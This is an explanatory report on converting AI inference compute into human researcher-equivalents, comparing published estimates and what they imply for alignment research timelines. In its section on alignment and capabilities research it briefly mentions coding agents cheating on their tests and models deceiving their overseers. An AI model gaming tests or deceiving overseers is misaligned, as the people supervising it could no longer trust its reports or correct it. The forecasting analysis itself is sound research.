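# Inference compute and alignment research: how many researcher-equivalents AI labor could supply

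## What does it mean to count AI labor in human researchers?

Inference compute is the computing power that runs an AI model after training. If the model can do research, a company with more inference compute can run more AI researchers. Forecasters often express this labor in researcher-equivalents. One researcher-equivalent is the amount of AI labor that does the work of one human researcher over the same period. Forecasters can use this unit to compare a data center with a research department, and to ask how soon AI labor could finish research that would take people decades, including research on how to keep AI systems safe.

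### What else the chips could be doing

Suppose a company has 100,000 AI chips, which are processors built to do huge numbers of calculations at once. It can't quickly get more. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI hardware, reports in *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) that leaders at most major AI companies want more chips than they can buy. So the company has to take chips from other work to run AI researchers.

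Some chips answer customers' requests, which brings in money to pay for the rest. Some train the next model, and others run experiments to test research ideas, often by training a small model to see whether a change helps. The remaining chips can run AI researchers.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides the list more finely. It splits training into pre-training, the first long pass over a mass of text, and mid-training and post-training, which refine the model's skills and behavior. It lists model evaluation separately, and it distinguishes inference inside the company, where AI agents write code and do research, from inference for customers. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, adds generating artificial training data and monitoring, in which a cheaper model checks what other models read and write.

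Companies publish little about how they divide their chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates from reported figures that OpenAI used roughly half its chips in 2025 for research and development and half for serving its products. At least in 2024, most of the research and development compute went to experiments and other research rather than final training runs.

These uses also depend on one another, because AI researchers produce ideas that take chips to test. Dean limits the share for AI researchers because a company that ran many more of them would have plenty of research labor but too little compute for experiments.

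Educating a human researcher takes decades and yields one researcher, whereas a company can train a model once and then run as many copies as its chips allow. Twice the chips can run twice the copies. In *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, a September 2023 talk, Davidson argues that a company that has just trained a model able to do AI research still has the chips it used for training and can use them to run the model. A large workforce could therefore appear almost at once, unless the company wants those chips for the next training run.

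Extra training compute can substitute for inference compute. In the economic model of Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many*, output is proportional to I × T^c, where I is inference compute, T is training compute, and c determines how much of one can replace the other. Epoch AI takes c to be around 1, with a lot of uncertainty. At c = 1, a model trained with ten times the compute does the same work with a tenth of the inference compute. This substitution works only within limits, often a few orders of magnitude. Even so, we can't infer much from the number of copies a company can run without knowing how well it trained them.

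### Tokens, FLOP and H100-equivalents

Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A token averages about three quarters of an English word. To write one token, a model makes one pass through its parameters, the numbers set by training. *Counting AGIs*, an essay on how many human-level AI systems their first developer could run, gives the usual rule of thumb that a pass takes two floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter. Each FLOP is a single addition or multiplication. A model with 100 billion parameters therefore uses about 200 billion FLOP per token. Many models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the rule then counts only those.

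Chips differ in speed, so forecasters convert them into a common unit, the H100-equivalent, named after a chip Nvidia released in 2022. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. The peak rate of Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times the H100's, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

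H100-equivalents measure arithmetic capacity, but memory speed often limits how fast a model writes. For each new token, the chip has to fetch the model's parameters and stored results for the text so far from memory, which can take longer than the arithmetic. Dean therefore switches from H100-equivalents to memory bandwidth, the speed at which chips read their memory, when discussing AI researchers. The two kinds of measure can diverge quickly. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year in which 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A stock of H100-equivalents thus gives only a rough idea of how many tokens a company can produce. A more careful estimate models the reading of a prompt and the writing of the answer separately, as Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* does for the world's chips.

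### The basic formula

Given a figure for tokens, the conversion into researchers is one division:

> researcher-equivalents = tokens generated per day ÷ tokens needed for one researcher-day of work

Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* uses this form for workers in general. *Counting AGIs* divides the available compute by the compute one AI needs. The two methods are equivalent because compute equals tokens multiplied by FLOP per token.

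In an invented example, the company gives 10,000 of its 100,000 chips to AI researchers, and each chip performs 200 trillion FLOP per second after the usual losses. Running the 100-billion-parameter model from above, each chip generates 1,000 tokens a second, so the 10,000 chips generate 10 million a second, or 864 billion a day. If the model needs 10 million tokens to do a human researcher's day of work, the company has 86,400 researcher-equivalents. This count is nominal, meaning it is the available tokens divided by an assumed number of tokens per researcher-day, before any discount for quality or bottlenecks.

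The estimate depends almost entirely on how many tokens a researcher-day is assumed to require. If it requires a billion, the same chips supply 864 researcher-equivalents. The same uncertainty affects *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference*, which works backward from AI labor to electricity demand and describes the number of tokens per unit of useful work as poorly measured.

Epoch AI uses two methods to convert between tokens and human labor. The first estimates how many words a person thinks in a working day and converts them into tokens. The second gives a model tasks that take people a known time and counts the tokens it uses. The two methods can give very different results, which is one reason published estimates vary so widely. The results also depend on the task. GPT-5, for example, translates a text using far fewer tokens than a human translator's thinking would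 amount to. Research is probably among the more token-intensive tasks, because so much of it goes into attempts that fail.

### Copies, speed and quality

The formula gives the example's figure of 86,400 for very different workforces. If each copy of the model writes 50 tokens a second, 200,000 copies are running at once, and each does a little under half a researcher-day of work per day. If each copy writes 500 tokens a second and total output is the same, there are 20,000 copies, each doing the work of more than four researchers.

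Running a copy faster is different from running more copies when each step of a task has to wait for the last. If a long proof has to be worked out one step at a time, a copy that works ten times as fast finishes it in a tenth of the time, but ten times as many copies may not finish it any sooner.

Counting individual AI workers also has problems. *Counting AGIs* suggests that one AI working at ten times human speed may be more like ten workers, and notes that a company might run a single central system across many computers, with no separate workers to count. Even a copy that works at human speed does three eight-hour shifts a day, because it doesn't sleep. The essay therefore uses human equivalents instead.

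A company can run fewer, faster copies on the same chips, but this reduces their total output. Chips normally run many copies together in a batch, fetching the parameters from memory once and using them for every copy. With a smaller batch, the chips have less stored text to fetch, so each copy runs faster, but each fetch of the parameters yields only a few tokens. Spreading the model over more chips speeds it up further, until traffic between the chips limits the speed. In Dean's worked case, switching from very many slow copies to a few fast ones makes each copy 30 times as fast and cuts total output to about a fifteenth. At that ratio, the hypothetical company could have 86,400 researcher-equivalents of slow labor or about 6,000 of fast labor.

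Quality is harder to include in the count. *Counting AGIs* proposes a factor for it called "capabilities per token". A model that scores 0.001 needs a thousand tokens where a person would need one, perhaps because it often has to find and correct its own mistakes. Davidson raises a similar possibility, that the first AI able to automate AI research might need a thousand steps to match one second of human work, but argues that later systems will match an expert in a few steps, eliminating the discount. The formula can account for this kind of inefficiency by raising the number of tokens per researcher-day.

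Other shortfalls can't be converted into a number of tokens. Epoch AI notes that people can do many tasks that AI systems (as of late 2025) could not do with any amount of inference compute, and it counts only the tasks that AI can do. This is a serious restriction for research. Chan and colleagues divide AI research into generating and ranking ideas, designing experiments (including writing the code), running them, and analyzing the results. A model might write excellent code but have poor research taste, the skill of choosing which questions and experiments are worth pursuing. Counting it as 60% of a researcher wouldn't be useful, because people would still have to pick the ideas even if a hundred thousand copies were writing the code.

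The quality of AI labor can also exceed the human average. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D* describes a hypothetical firm, AutomatedCorp, that has 50 times the serial time (time for steps that must follow one another) and 50 times the workforce of an ordinary AI company, and employs only world-class researchers and engineers. Multiplying the time by the workforce gives 2,500 times the labor, without counting the staff's greater talent.

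### Alignment research and capabilities research

Chan and colleagues count both capabilities research and research on safety and security as AI research and development. Capabilities research makes AI systems able to do more, or to do the same at lower cost. Alignment research is the part of safety research that tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and to find out whether they do. Safety research also covers other work, such as safeguards against people who would misuse a model. Typical alignment work includes interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it computes, and testing whether a model will deceive the people who oversee it.

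The same copy of a model can work on either safety or capabilities research, so the company's managers decide how much of the AI labor goes to each. The split can be hard for outsiders to determine because much of the work serves both purposes. For example, in reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and developers train the model toward the ones people prefer. Alignment researchers did much to develop this method, and it became one of the more commercially valuable techniques in the field because it is a standard way to turn a raw language model into a usable assistant. Similarly, a method that stops coding agents from cheating on their tests makes the agent more trustworthy and the product better. Two people could therefore examine the same company's research and honestly report quite different safety shares of its AI labor.

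Capabilities research can also help alignment. Making a model cheaper to run is capabilities research by any definition. But Davidson observes that for an AI able to do all of a researcher's work, a tenfold cut in running costs is like a tenfold increase in the workforce, and alignment teams could draw on that workforce too.

### From researcher-years to calendar time

People who plan research often measure it in researcher-years. Suppose an alignment agenda needs 10,000 of them (another invented number) and 200 people are working on it, so they will finish in 50 years. If the company has 86,400 researcher-equivalents of AI labor and assigns 5% of them to the agenda, that adds 4,320 to the 200 people, and the work takes a little over two years. If a researcher-day takes a billion tokens and the company has only 864 researcher-equivalents, the same 5% adds 43, and the work takes 41 years.

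The two cases have the same chips, agenda and safety share. They differ in one assumption about tokens, which determines whether AI labor transforms the schedule or barely changes it. The schedule matters because the 95% of AI labor not spent on safety is also at work. Davidson worries that a burst of fast progress could come just when dangerous new capabilities are emerging and alignment techniques that used to work are starting to fail.

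Dividing researcher-years by researchers also assumes that the work can be split evenly among any number of workers. This may not be true. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* treats the amount of research that can usefully be done in parallel as a separate limit. In Jones (2025), *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the gain from AI depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are.

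## How many researchers could today's inference compute supply?

Most published estimates for a single leading company are in the millions of researcher-equivalents. Epoch AI's median for OpenAI in late 2025 is 7 million, and a paper from September 2026 gives 20 million. Other methods, applied to a fleet of the same size, give results from about 100,000 to 80 million. Most of the spread comes from uncertainty about how much computing a researcher-day takes, which outsiders know much less precisely than the number of chips, known to within a factor of about two.

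### From chips to tokens

In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, from October 2025, Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's total compute from press reports at about 1.1 million H100-equivalents and assigns 44% of that, or about 480,000, to inference.

At their peak 8-bit speed, 480,000 H100s would perform about 8 × 10^25 FLOP a day. Chips running language models fall far short of that peak, and Epoch AI assumes they reach 5% to 30% of it. It uses a round figure of 10^25 FLOP a day, about an eighth of the peak. OpenAI doesn't publish the size of GPT-5, its main model at the time, so Epoch AI guesses that each token uses between 50 billion and 300 billion parameters. At two FLOP per parameter, a token takes 100 billion to 600 billion FLOP, so the fleet can produce very roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day.

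Epoch AI also estimates daily tokens from usage. ChatGPT users sent 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, nearly six times as many as a year earlier, which suggests around 4 billion a day by September. At an assumed 4,000 tokens per message, that makes 16 trillion tokens a day. Adding a quarter for businesses that connect their own software to the models brings the total to 20 trillion. Epoch AI combines the two approaches to get a median of 19 trillion tokens a day.

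The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but the chip-based range spans a factor of ten and the figure of 4,000 tokens per message is a guess. Epoch AI also compares its total with Google's, whose models processed more than 30 trillion tokens a day in July 2025. The comparison is loose because Google's count may not be limited to tokens its models write. In *Is a compute crunch coming*, Epoch AI notes that a later Google figure, 1.2 billion tokens a second, very likely also includes tokens the models read. At that later rate, if the models read eight tokens for each one they write, they write about 11 trillion a day. These totals are still within a factor of a few of one another, much closer than the estimates of how much inference compute a researcher-day takes.

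### From tokens to workers

For its first conversion, Epoch AI assumes that people think at about 380 words a minute. Over eight hours that comes to 182,000 words, or about 240,000 tokens. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by 240,000 gives 80 million workers. Epoch AI doesn't base its estimate on this number, because the calculation treats a token of human thought as worth exactly one GPT-5 token.

The second conversion uses data from METR, a research organization that tests AI agents on tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each task takes a person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* fits a curve to an agent's successes and failures to estimate its "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. Epoch AI uses only the token counts. GPT-5 typically uses between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person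 an hour. Epoch AI multiplies this by eight to get 800,000 to 8 million tokens for a workday. At that rate, 19 trillion tokens supply between 2.4 million and 24 million workers.

Combining the two conversions gives a median of 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The median is close to the middle of the task-based range and far below the 80 million estimated from thinking speed. Quoting the median alone would be falsely precise, because the top of the interval is about 750 times the bottom.

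In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) use the same method with data from AI research. They estimate that OpenAI can generate on the order of 10^13 tokens a day and that a researcher-day takes 5 × 10^5 tokens, which gives 20 million researchers. They allow for the tokens per researcher-day being ten times higher or lower, so their range is 2 million to 200 million.

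They start with about half as many tokens as Epoch AI but estimate nearly three times as many researchers, because they divide by 500,000 tokens, whereas Epoch AI's task data suggest dividing by several million. The 500,000 figure comes from RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research problems, in which a good score requires experimentation and careful use of computing power. Chan and colleagues report that models wrote that many tokens on average in runs of up to eight hours.

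That figure is probably too low for a researcher-day. It counts the tokens an agent uses in up to eight hours of running time, which equals a researcher-day only if the agent achieves as much as a person would in eight hours. METR (2026) cites RE-Bench as a case where agents beat human experts on small budgets but fall behind on large ones. If the agents had already fallen behind by the eighth hour, they would have needed more tokens to match the human, and perhaps no number would have been enough.

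The 500,000 figure also leaves out everything the agents read. *Compute as People*, by caseymilkweed, quotes fuller token counts from the RE-Bench paper, in which an average eight-hour run used 29 million input tokens and 499,000 output tokens. The agents read about 58 tokens for each one they wrote because an agent repeatedly rereads code, results and its own earlier steps.

All this reading reduces how much a fleet can write. In *Is a compute crunch coming*, Epoch AI modeled a large open model running on the world's newest Nvidia chips. If each request has 8,000 tokens to read and 1,000 to write, those chips can write 20 billion tokens a second. That falls to 6 billion with 25,000 tokens to read, and to 500 million with 128,000. The drop would probably be less than fortyfold for research agents, because Epoch AI treats every request as new, whereas a company can store and reuse much of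 the processing of text that an agent has already read. But a fleet that writes 19 trillion tokens a day for chatbot users would probably write several times fewer for agents on long projects.

### Brains and prices

Some forecasters divide the available computing power by an estimate of the brain's instead of using tokens. In one example, Epoch AI assumes the brain performs 10^15 FLOP per second, or 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP a day, so 10^25 FLOP a day is enough for a little over 100,000 brains. Epoch AI says this is around 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but its figures differ by a factor of about 70.

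Even a factor of 70 overstates the disagreement, because this method counts brains that run around the clock, while Epoch AI's other conversions count eight-hour workdays. In workdays, the same chips supply about 350,000 workers, a twentieth of 7 million. The remaining gap exists because GPT-5 does a workday's worth of the tasks it can do with much less arithmetic than this brain would use. Eight hours of the brain takes 2.9 × 10^19 FLOP, while eight million GPT-5 tokens take 4.8 × 10^18 at Epoch AI's highest figure for FLOP per token. The brain figure is very uncertain, and it doesn't show whether a given AI system needs as much arithmetic as a person, so this method deserves less weight than measured token use.

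caseymilkweed converts through money instead. An average RE-Bench run cost about $123, against $1,855 for the human expert. Repricing the tokens, caseymilkweed reckons that $80 of model use equals 13 hours of human labor, or about $6 an hour. (The 13 hours seem to be the $1,855 divided by a Google engineer's hourly pay of $143.61.) That was about half the price of an hour on an H100 from Amazon's cloud service, so half an H100-hour buys an hour of expert labor. The world had about 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2024, enough for 8 million hours of labor every hour. Against roughly a billion knowledge workers, caseymilkweed concludes, AI is small.

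The result depends heavily on the chip's rental price. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts one-year H100 rentals in the low $2s an hour during 2024, while caseymilkweed's arithmetic implies about $12. At $2, the same $6 pays for three H100-hours instead of half of one, so the world's chips supply a sixth as many workers. But part of the $6 is the AI company's profit margin, not computing, which raises the number of workers.

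The table compares the methods on one fleet, using Epoch AI's 480,000 H100-equivalents, 19 trillion tokens a day and eight-hour workdays. The last column gives the exchange rate, the number of researcher-equivalents per H100-equivalent.

| Basis | One researcher-day takes | Researcher-equivalents | Per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human thinking speed (Epoch AI) | 240,000 tokens | 80 million | 165 |
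| RE-Bench output (Chan and colleagues) | 500,000 tokens | 38 million | 80 |
| METR tasks (Epoch AI) | 0.8 to 8 million tokens | 2.4 to 24 million | 5 to 50 |
| Cost of agent runs (caseymilkweed) | 4 H100-hours | 2.9 million | 6 |
| Human brain (Epoch AI) | 2.9 × 10^19 FLOP | 350,000 | 0.7 |

The results differ by a factor of more than 200 even with the chips held fixed. The two methods that use the cost or token count of whole agent tasks, in the third and fourth rows, give estimates that overlap in the low millions. These methods aren't fully independent, since METR's task suite includes RE-Bench, but they arguably come closest to measuring work.

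### The fleet since 2025

The 480,000 figure is now more than a year old. The *AI Chip Users Documentation* puts OpenAI's total at 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.25 million to 2.19 million. Epoch AI derives this from OpenAI's statement that it used 1.9 gigawatts of data center power. A separate calculation from reported cloud spending gives 1.64 million, so the estimate looks fairly reliable. Epoch AI is less sure of its estimates for Google DeepMind (1.58 million) and Anthropic (1.19 million), but either company could supply roughly as many researcher-equivalents as OpenAI.

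OpenAI had around 870,000 H100-equivalents for inference at the end of the year, with half its chips serving users. At about 15 workers per H100-equivalent, the rate behind Epoch AI's median estimate, those chips would supply 13 million workers.

The count has kept rising in 2026. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year through 2024 and 2025. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 spending, and Epoch AI expects its capacity to more than triple. If half of that capacity still serves users, OpenAI will end 2026 with at least 2.6 million H100-equivalents for inference. That is nearly 40 million nominal researcher-equivalents, if model size and tokens per task stay the same.

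### Is there a fixed price for a researcher-day?

Multiplying the tokens for a one-hour task by eight assumes that cost is proportional to task length. Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* gives reasons to doubt this. Ord uses METR's chart of time horizon against spending to estimate each model's cost per hour of human work. At their cheapest, the models range from $0.40 an hour for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for OpenAI's o3, compared with $120 for a human engineer. The hourly cost rises as models approach the limit of what they can do. GPT-5 costs about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. At its limit of about an hour and a half, o3 costs $350 an hour.

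If GPT-5 needs nine times as many tokens per hour of work on two-hour tasks, it would presumably need still more on a full day's task, and Epoch AI's 7 million would fall below 800,000. Ord's costs may be too high for two reasons. First, as Ord points out, METR seems to have estimated the prices of the OpenAI models from an older, more expensive model. Second, Ord divides a spending limit by the time horizon, but that limit also has to cover attempts at tasks much longer than the horizon. Both problems affect the dollar figures more clearly than the upward slope, though the second could also produce some of the slope.

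Token counts for a later model support a similar conclusion, with similar problems. When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model from late 2025, it allowed 32 million tokens per attempt and saw only modest gains beyond 5 million. The model's time horizon was about two hours and 40 minutes. If a task of that length takes 5 million tokens, a workday takes 15 million, and 19 trillion tokens a day supply 1.3 million workers. Most attempts probably need fewer than 5 million tokens. METR also warns against comparing token counts between models, because the software around each model affects how many tokens it uses.

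There is little data on tasks that take a whole workday, even for humans. METR (2026) has 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its updated suite, but it has timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest.

METR's July 2026 test raises a harder problem for the whole method. The test used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to cut the time needed to train a small language model. Interviews with two prolific contributors suggested that people need about 16 hours, or $2,400 of labor, for each 1% improvement. METR then had AI agents work on the contest code and looked for the budget at which agents and people would make the same progress, which it calls the expenditure horizon.

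GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. Their apparent gains disappeared when METR retested their final code. The newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 did find improvements, but no model's horizon exceeded about $3,000, which pays for 20 hours of human labor. Beyond that point, the same money achieved more when spent on people. METR's explanation is that an agent can find only certain kinds of improvement, and once it has found those, running it again adds little.

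On the speedrun, the best agents could replace a researcher for two or three days, after which the number of tokens needed per researcher-day climbed steeply. No number of tokens would be enough for GPT-5, the model behind Epoch AI's figure of 7 million. The speedrun is only one problem, and METR ran only six of these long attempts. The speedrun is also closer to actual AI research than most of the tasks in the token data, because people had already found the easy gains.

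In most runs, 70% to 90% of the cost went on experiments rather than tokens. METR thinks its setup was wasteful, since the agents had constant access to a large group of chips, but none of the estimates in the table include the cost of experiments.

Spending inside OpenAI also suggests that agent labor takes more inference than the token estimates imply. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the median member of the research organization uses more than $600 of inference a day at customer prices, and the top tenth use more than $7,000, which puts the average above $900. The organization gets 3.1 agent-workdays (eight hours of running time each) for each human workday. That is roughly $300 or more per agent-workday, while Epoch AI's figures for GPT-5 imply $8 to $80 for a full day of human-equivalent work. Newer models may cost more per token, and an agent may do more or less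 than a person in eight hours. Still, the comparison makes the lower half of Epoch AI's interval more likely.

### What all the estimates take for granted

These counts apply only to tasks that the models can already do. Agents at OpenAI now succeed at many tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, but OpenAI's own measurements for the six months to July 2026 show that people stepped in at least once in over half of those successes. High-level planning accounts for a tiny fraction of what the agents write. A nominal workforce of 7 million would need a great many people to supervise it.

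Forecasters also assume that an expert-level AI will cost no more to run than today's models. Chan and colleagues state that their central estimate of 20 million applies to top researchers only under this assumption. But the first such system might be much larger, or think for much longer before each step. If it needed ten times the compute per researcher-day, the estimate would drop to 2 million, at least until falling prices made up the difference.

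Finally, the counts include the entire inference fleet, which is already in use. Epoch AI's usage-based estimate counts ChatGPT messages and business customers' requests, so OpenAI could put all 19 trillion tokens into research only by turning those users away. Companies devote far less than that to research. Epoch AI estimates that the leading AI companies have around 10,000 staff combined. Even if OpenAI's research organization were that large, 3.1 agent-workdays per person would come to 31,000 a day, less than half a percent of the 7 million.

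## What numbers do takeoff models and scenarios use?

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from automating AI research to greatly exceeding human experts. Expert-level AI doesn't exist yet, so nobody can measure how many tokens it will use in a day of research. Forecasters have therefore estimated the size of the AI workforce from the compute needed to train such an AI, or from the chips its developer is likely to have. Their figures range from about 20,000 to about 300 million human equivalents.

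### Running copies on the training chips

The earliest of these estimates rest on the fact that training a large model takes far more compute than running it. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on the blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky used figures from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates the compute needed for human-level AI from comparisons with the brain. Karnofsky assumed that the first AI able to do almost any intellectual task would take 10^30 FLOP to train and 10^14 FLOP per second to run. Training would therefore take as much compute as running one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years. With the same amount of compute again, a company could run about 300 million copies for a year each.

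Neither input came from a real system. To perform 10^30 FLOP in a year, a company would need about 32 million H100s running at their full 16-bit speed, roughly 18 times OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025. The number of copies shrinks in proportion to the training compute. If a company reached human-level AI with a thousandth of that compute, and each copy needed the same amount of compute to run, it could run 300,000 copies. On this argument, the sooner human-level AI arrives, the fewer copies its developer can run at first.

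Davidson used the same reasoning in the 2023 talk at Anthropic. The toy calculation assumed that the training chips could run 40 million forward passes a second. If each pass equaled one second of an expert's thinking, the chips could do the work of 40 million experts at once. Davidson divided this by 1,000 to allow for an inefficient first system. The resulting 40,000 is still far more than the hundreds of people who, by Davidson's count, were then advancing the best models.

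Finnveden (2023), in *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs*, worked the argument out in general form. Suppose a model has p parameters and its developers train it on m tokens for each parameter, so m × p tokens in all. Training takes about three times as much compute per token as running the model, because working out how to adjust the parameters takes twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. The whole training run therefore uses as much compute as generating 3 × m × p tokens. If the run lasted N seconds, the same chips can afterwards produce:

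> tokens per second = 3 × m × p ÷ N

The compute needed per token cancels out. A larger model uses more compute per token, but its developers also need more chips to train it in the same time, and those chips more than offset the increase.

To get a lower bound for the whole world, Finnveden assumed a year-long training run at 10^21 FLOP per second, a quarter of what the world's AI chips could then perform. Finnveden set m, the ratio of training tokens to parameters, to 20, as DeepMind researchers had recommended in 2022 after training their Chinchilla model. Finnveden also doubled the usual two FLOP per parameter to four, since chips reach only about half their peak speed. The largest model that fits this budget has about 11 trillion parameters. (One line of the post gives 16 trillion, apparently by mistake, since the result follows from 11 trillion.) Each token then takes 4.4 × 10^13 FLOP,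 so 10^21 FLOP per second yields 23 million tokens a second.

The number of AIs that 23 million tokens a second could support depends on how fast each one runs. Google's PaLM, one of the largest models of the time, could generate about 34 tokens a second, and GPT-4 usually generated 20 or fewer for customers. Finnveden guessed that future systems might reach 50. At that speed, the total is enough for about 460,000 AIs running at once, which Finnveden rounds to 500,000.

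Finnveden's 2 trillion tokens a day come to about 23 million a second. If each token were worth a second of a researcher's thinking, that would match 23 million researchers, far more than the number of people working on AI. Finnveden concluded that AI would overtake people's total contribution to AI research while its average token was still worth much less than a second of human thought. The first automated research workforce would then consist of a great many mediocre or specialized AIs. Finnveden didn't convert the tokens into researchers, but they would supply 4 million researcher-equivalents at Chan and colleagues' rate, or between 250,000 and 2.5 million based on Epoch AI's task data.

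Finnveden's minimum for the world's token output has held up. Epoch AI's median estimate is that OpenAI alone was generating about 220 million tokens a second in late 2025, ten times that minimum. Models have stayed much smaller than the one in Finnveden's example, which has more than 30 times as many parameters as Epoch AI's highest guess for GPT-5. The post did miss one development. A reader pointed out in a later Alignment Forum review of the post that models such as OpenAI's o1 can give better answers when they generate more tokens, so extra compute can improve the quality of AI labor as well as increase its quantity. Finnveden replied that much of this still amounts to a lot of mediocre thinking that adds up to something as useful as better thinking.

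### Greenblatt's 20,000

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, concluded around the end of 2024 that if developers first reach expert level by spending heavily on inference for each task, they won't be able to afford many AI experts at once.

Greenblatt estimates the supply of AI labor from a company's compute spending. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute in 2024, or $570,000 an hour. If that triples each year for three years, it reaches $15 million an hour. Greenblatt puts a top human expert at $300 an hour and supposes that the first AI of that quality costs ten times as much, or $3,000 an hour, so the company could run 5,000 of them at once. Each works about four times as many hours a week as a person, which makes 20,000 human equivalents.

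The spending has followed this path closely. Tripling twice from 2024 gives $5.1 million an hour for 2026, and the $50 billion that OpenAI planned to spend this year comes to $5.7 million an hour. The factor of ten is an assumption, and the answer scales in proportion to it. If AI labor cost the same as a human expert, Greenblatt's company would have 200,000 human equivalents, and at a hundredth of the price it would have 20 million.

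Evidence from current models is mixed. Based on Epoch AI's token counts, AI labor on tasks that models can already do costs a small fraction of Greenblatt's wage of $2,400 a day. But in METR's speedrun test, people became more cost-effective than AI as budgets grew. METR's result is more directly relevant than the token counts because Greenblatt is estimating the price of the hardest research when AI can first do it.

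Greenblatt expected the shortage to be brief, possibly three months or less. If the cost of this labor fell fiftyfold in a year, the 20,000 would become a million. By then, the same budget might also buy a smaller number of AIs much more capable than the best human experts.

### OpenBrain's workforce in AI 2027

The most detailed figures come from *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, as it automates its own research. Co-author Romeo Dean, who wrote the hardware forecast, projected that the world's stock of AI chips would grow from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027. The leading company would by then use 15% to 20% of that stock, and would run AI researchers on 6% of its share.

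Dean estimated the model's size from GPT-4o, which may use 200 billion parameters per token, and from a forecast that training runs would reach 1,000 times GPT-4's compute by early 2027. Developers usually divide extra compute about equally between a larger model and more training data, so the model should grow by the square root of 1,000, or about 32 times. That gives roughly 6 trillion parameters, but Dean used 10 trillion. The model shrinks during 2027 because OpenBrain's AI researchers keep finding ways to fit the same ability into fewer parameters.

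Dean also assumed that the company would design its own inference chip, with 100 times the arithmetic capacity of an H100, 200 times its memory bandwidth and 17.8 terabytes of memory. A 10-trillion-parameter model stored at four bits per parameter fills 5 terabytes of the chip's memory. Dean reserved 1.8 terabytes for other purposes and used the remaining 11 for the text the copies are working on. Each copy needs about 25 gigabytes of this, so a chip can run 440 copies. To generate one more token for every copy, the chip has to read 16 terabytes, which it can do 45 times a second.

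To make each copy faster, the company could spread each instance of the model over four chips and run only 300 copies per instance. The same arithmetic then gives 230 tokens a second for each copy, assuming that traffic between the chips causes no delay. With 4,000 chips, the company could run 300,000 copies, which exactly matches Dean's figures for the first quarter of 2027.

| Quarter of 2027 | H100-equivalents running AI researchers | Parameters | Copies | Tokens per second per copy |
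|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 400,000 | 10 trillion | 300,000 | 230 |
| Second | 600,000 | 10 trillion | 400,000 | 290 |
| Third | 800,000 | 5 trillion | 500,000 | 360 |
| Fourth | 1 million | 2 trillion | 600,000 | 430 |

Dean's summary gives a larger figure for the end of the year than the table does for the fourth quarter. In the summary, about 1 million copies run at 50 times human thinking speed, or 500 words a second. In the table, each copy produces 430 tokens a second, which is about 320 words, or 32 times human speed at Dean's assumed ten words a second. Multiplying copies by speed gives 50 million human equivalents in the summary and 19 million in the table. Dean doesn't explain the difference, but the larger number may be attainable on his assumptions. Between the second and fourth quarters, the company gets two thirds more chips and the model shrinks to a fifth of its size.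 Together these changes could allow about eight times the output, but output in the table only a little more than doubles.

The AI 2027 scenario has fewer, faster copies than Dean's table. In March 2027, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, an AI that codes better than any person. AI 2027 equates these copies to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed, or 1.5 million coders' worth of labor. It puts algorithmic progress at four times its usual pace.

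By June, OpenBrain runs 250,000 copies on 6% of its compute and uses another 25% for experiments. A chart shows copies running at 30 times human speed in March and 50 times in September, and the text gives no separate speed for June. Algorithmic progress is now ten times as fast as it would be without AI. Only about half of ordinary AI progress comes from better algorithms. The other half comes from growth in compute, which continues at its normal rate, so overall progress is about five times as fast. If OpenBrain removed its remaining human researchers, the work would slow by half.

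In September the company switches to Agent-4, a better AI researcher than any human. The company runs 300,000 copies at 50 times human speed, or 15 million human equivalents, and algorithmic progress is about 50 times as fast as normal. Together the copies would write around 200 million tokens a second. Dean's third-quarter figures give a similar total, 180 million, but divide it differently between copies and speed.

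These counts assume a ratio of researcher-equivalents to chips similar to the ones forecasters use for today's models. Measured in eight-hour workdays, as in Epoch AI's estimates, OpenBrain's ratio in March is about 11 researcher-equivalents per H100-equivalent, compared with Epoch AI's median of about 15 for GPT-5. Dean's year-end summary implies 150, close to the ratio Epoch AI got from human thinking speed. That ratio is too high for GPT-5 but could be too low for an AI that thinks better than any person.

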